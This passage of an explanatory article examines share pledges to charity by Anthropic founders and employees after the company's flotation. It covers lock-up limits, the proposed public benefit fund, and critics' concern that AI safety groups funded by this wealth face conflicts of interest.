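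Most of the people who made these promises cannot yet sell most of their shares. Lock-up agreements let employees sell up to 10 per cent of their locked-up shares from the first day and more in stages from 15 December. The founders cannot sell most of theirs for 365 days (Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*), although Amodei sold about $280 million worth in the flotation, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Selling will also push the price down. The public bought about 7 per cent of the company in the flotation, and the promised shares come to more than twice that, so charities could not sell them all at once at today's price.

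Some of the promises are firmer than others. Employees cannot take back shares they have already given away, but the founders could delay their gifts or change their minds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The fund needs the stockholders' approval, and Anthropic announced it without explaining in detail who would run it or when it would pay out. The board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, and it has not disclosed the starting value (Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*).

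Charities are preparing for the money without counting on it. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. Shorb said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### AI safety work that depends on an AI company

Groups that test Anthropic's models, criticise the company or campaign for a slowdown may soon get much of their money from people whose wealth depends on its share price. A 10 per cent fall from the offer price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by $11 billion. Even if nobody is corrupt, researchers may avoid conclusions they expect donors to dislike, and donors may sincerely come to believe that whatever is good for Anthropic is good for safety.

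In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) thinks utilitarians are especially prone to this, because they can often persuade themselves that a self-serving act is for the general good. She cites a former Anthropic employee whose interviewer asked whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* similarly argues that the philosophy helps the very rich present their pursuit of wealth and power as noble.

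Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud at FTX's sister firm. DataRepublican, from the opposite side of politics, also says that AI safety work is circularly financed. The charge is wrong about the movement as a whole, since GiveWell alone expects to send about $1 billion to health programmes in 2026. It is fairer when applied to AI safety, where donors, researchers and company staff often belong to the same circle.

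Some of those involved have tried to limit the conflict. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They have not named the non-profit, which will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company and the new fund is for other kinds of giving. If so, the fund creates less of a problem than the personal gifts of founders and employees, who can support any safety group they like.

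A better defence is that Amodei has not always acted to protect the share price. He called for slower development two months before the flotation, when frightening investors could have cost him billions. On 30 November he wrote in an essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. The shares rose by about 16 per cent that day. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) relays a report that the essay did not cause the rise, but seemed to reassure investors by easing their fear of regulation. A short delay may therefore cost Anthropic nothing, and it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to give up much of its value.

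Donors could remove much of the conflict by selling their shares before they fund anyone who judges AI companies. The lock-ups prevent the founders from selling most of their shares until November 2027. Coxon says his former colleagues expect the next year or two to be "crunch time for humanity", so independent judgment of Anthropic may matter most while its founders still have most of their wealth in the company.
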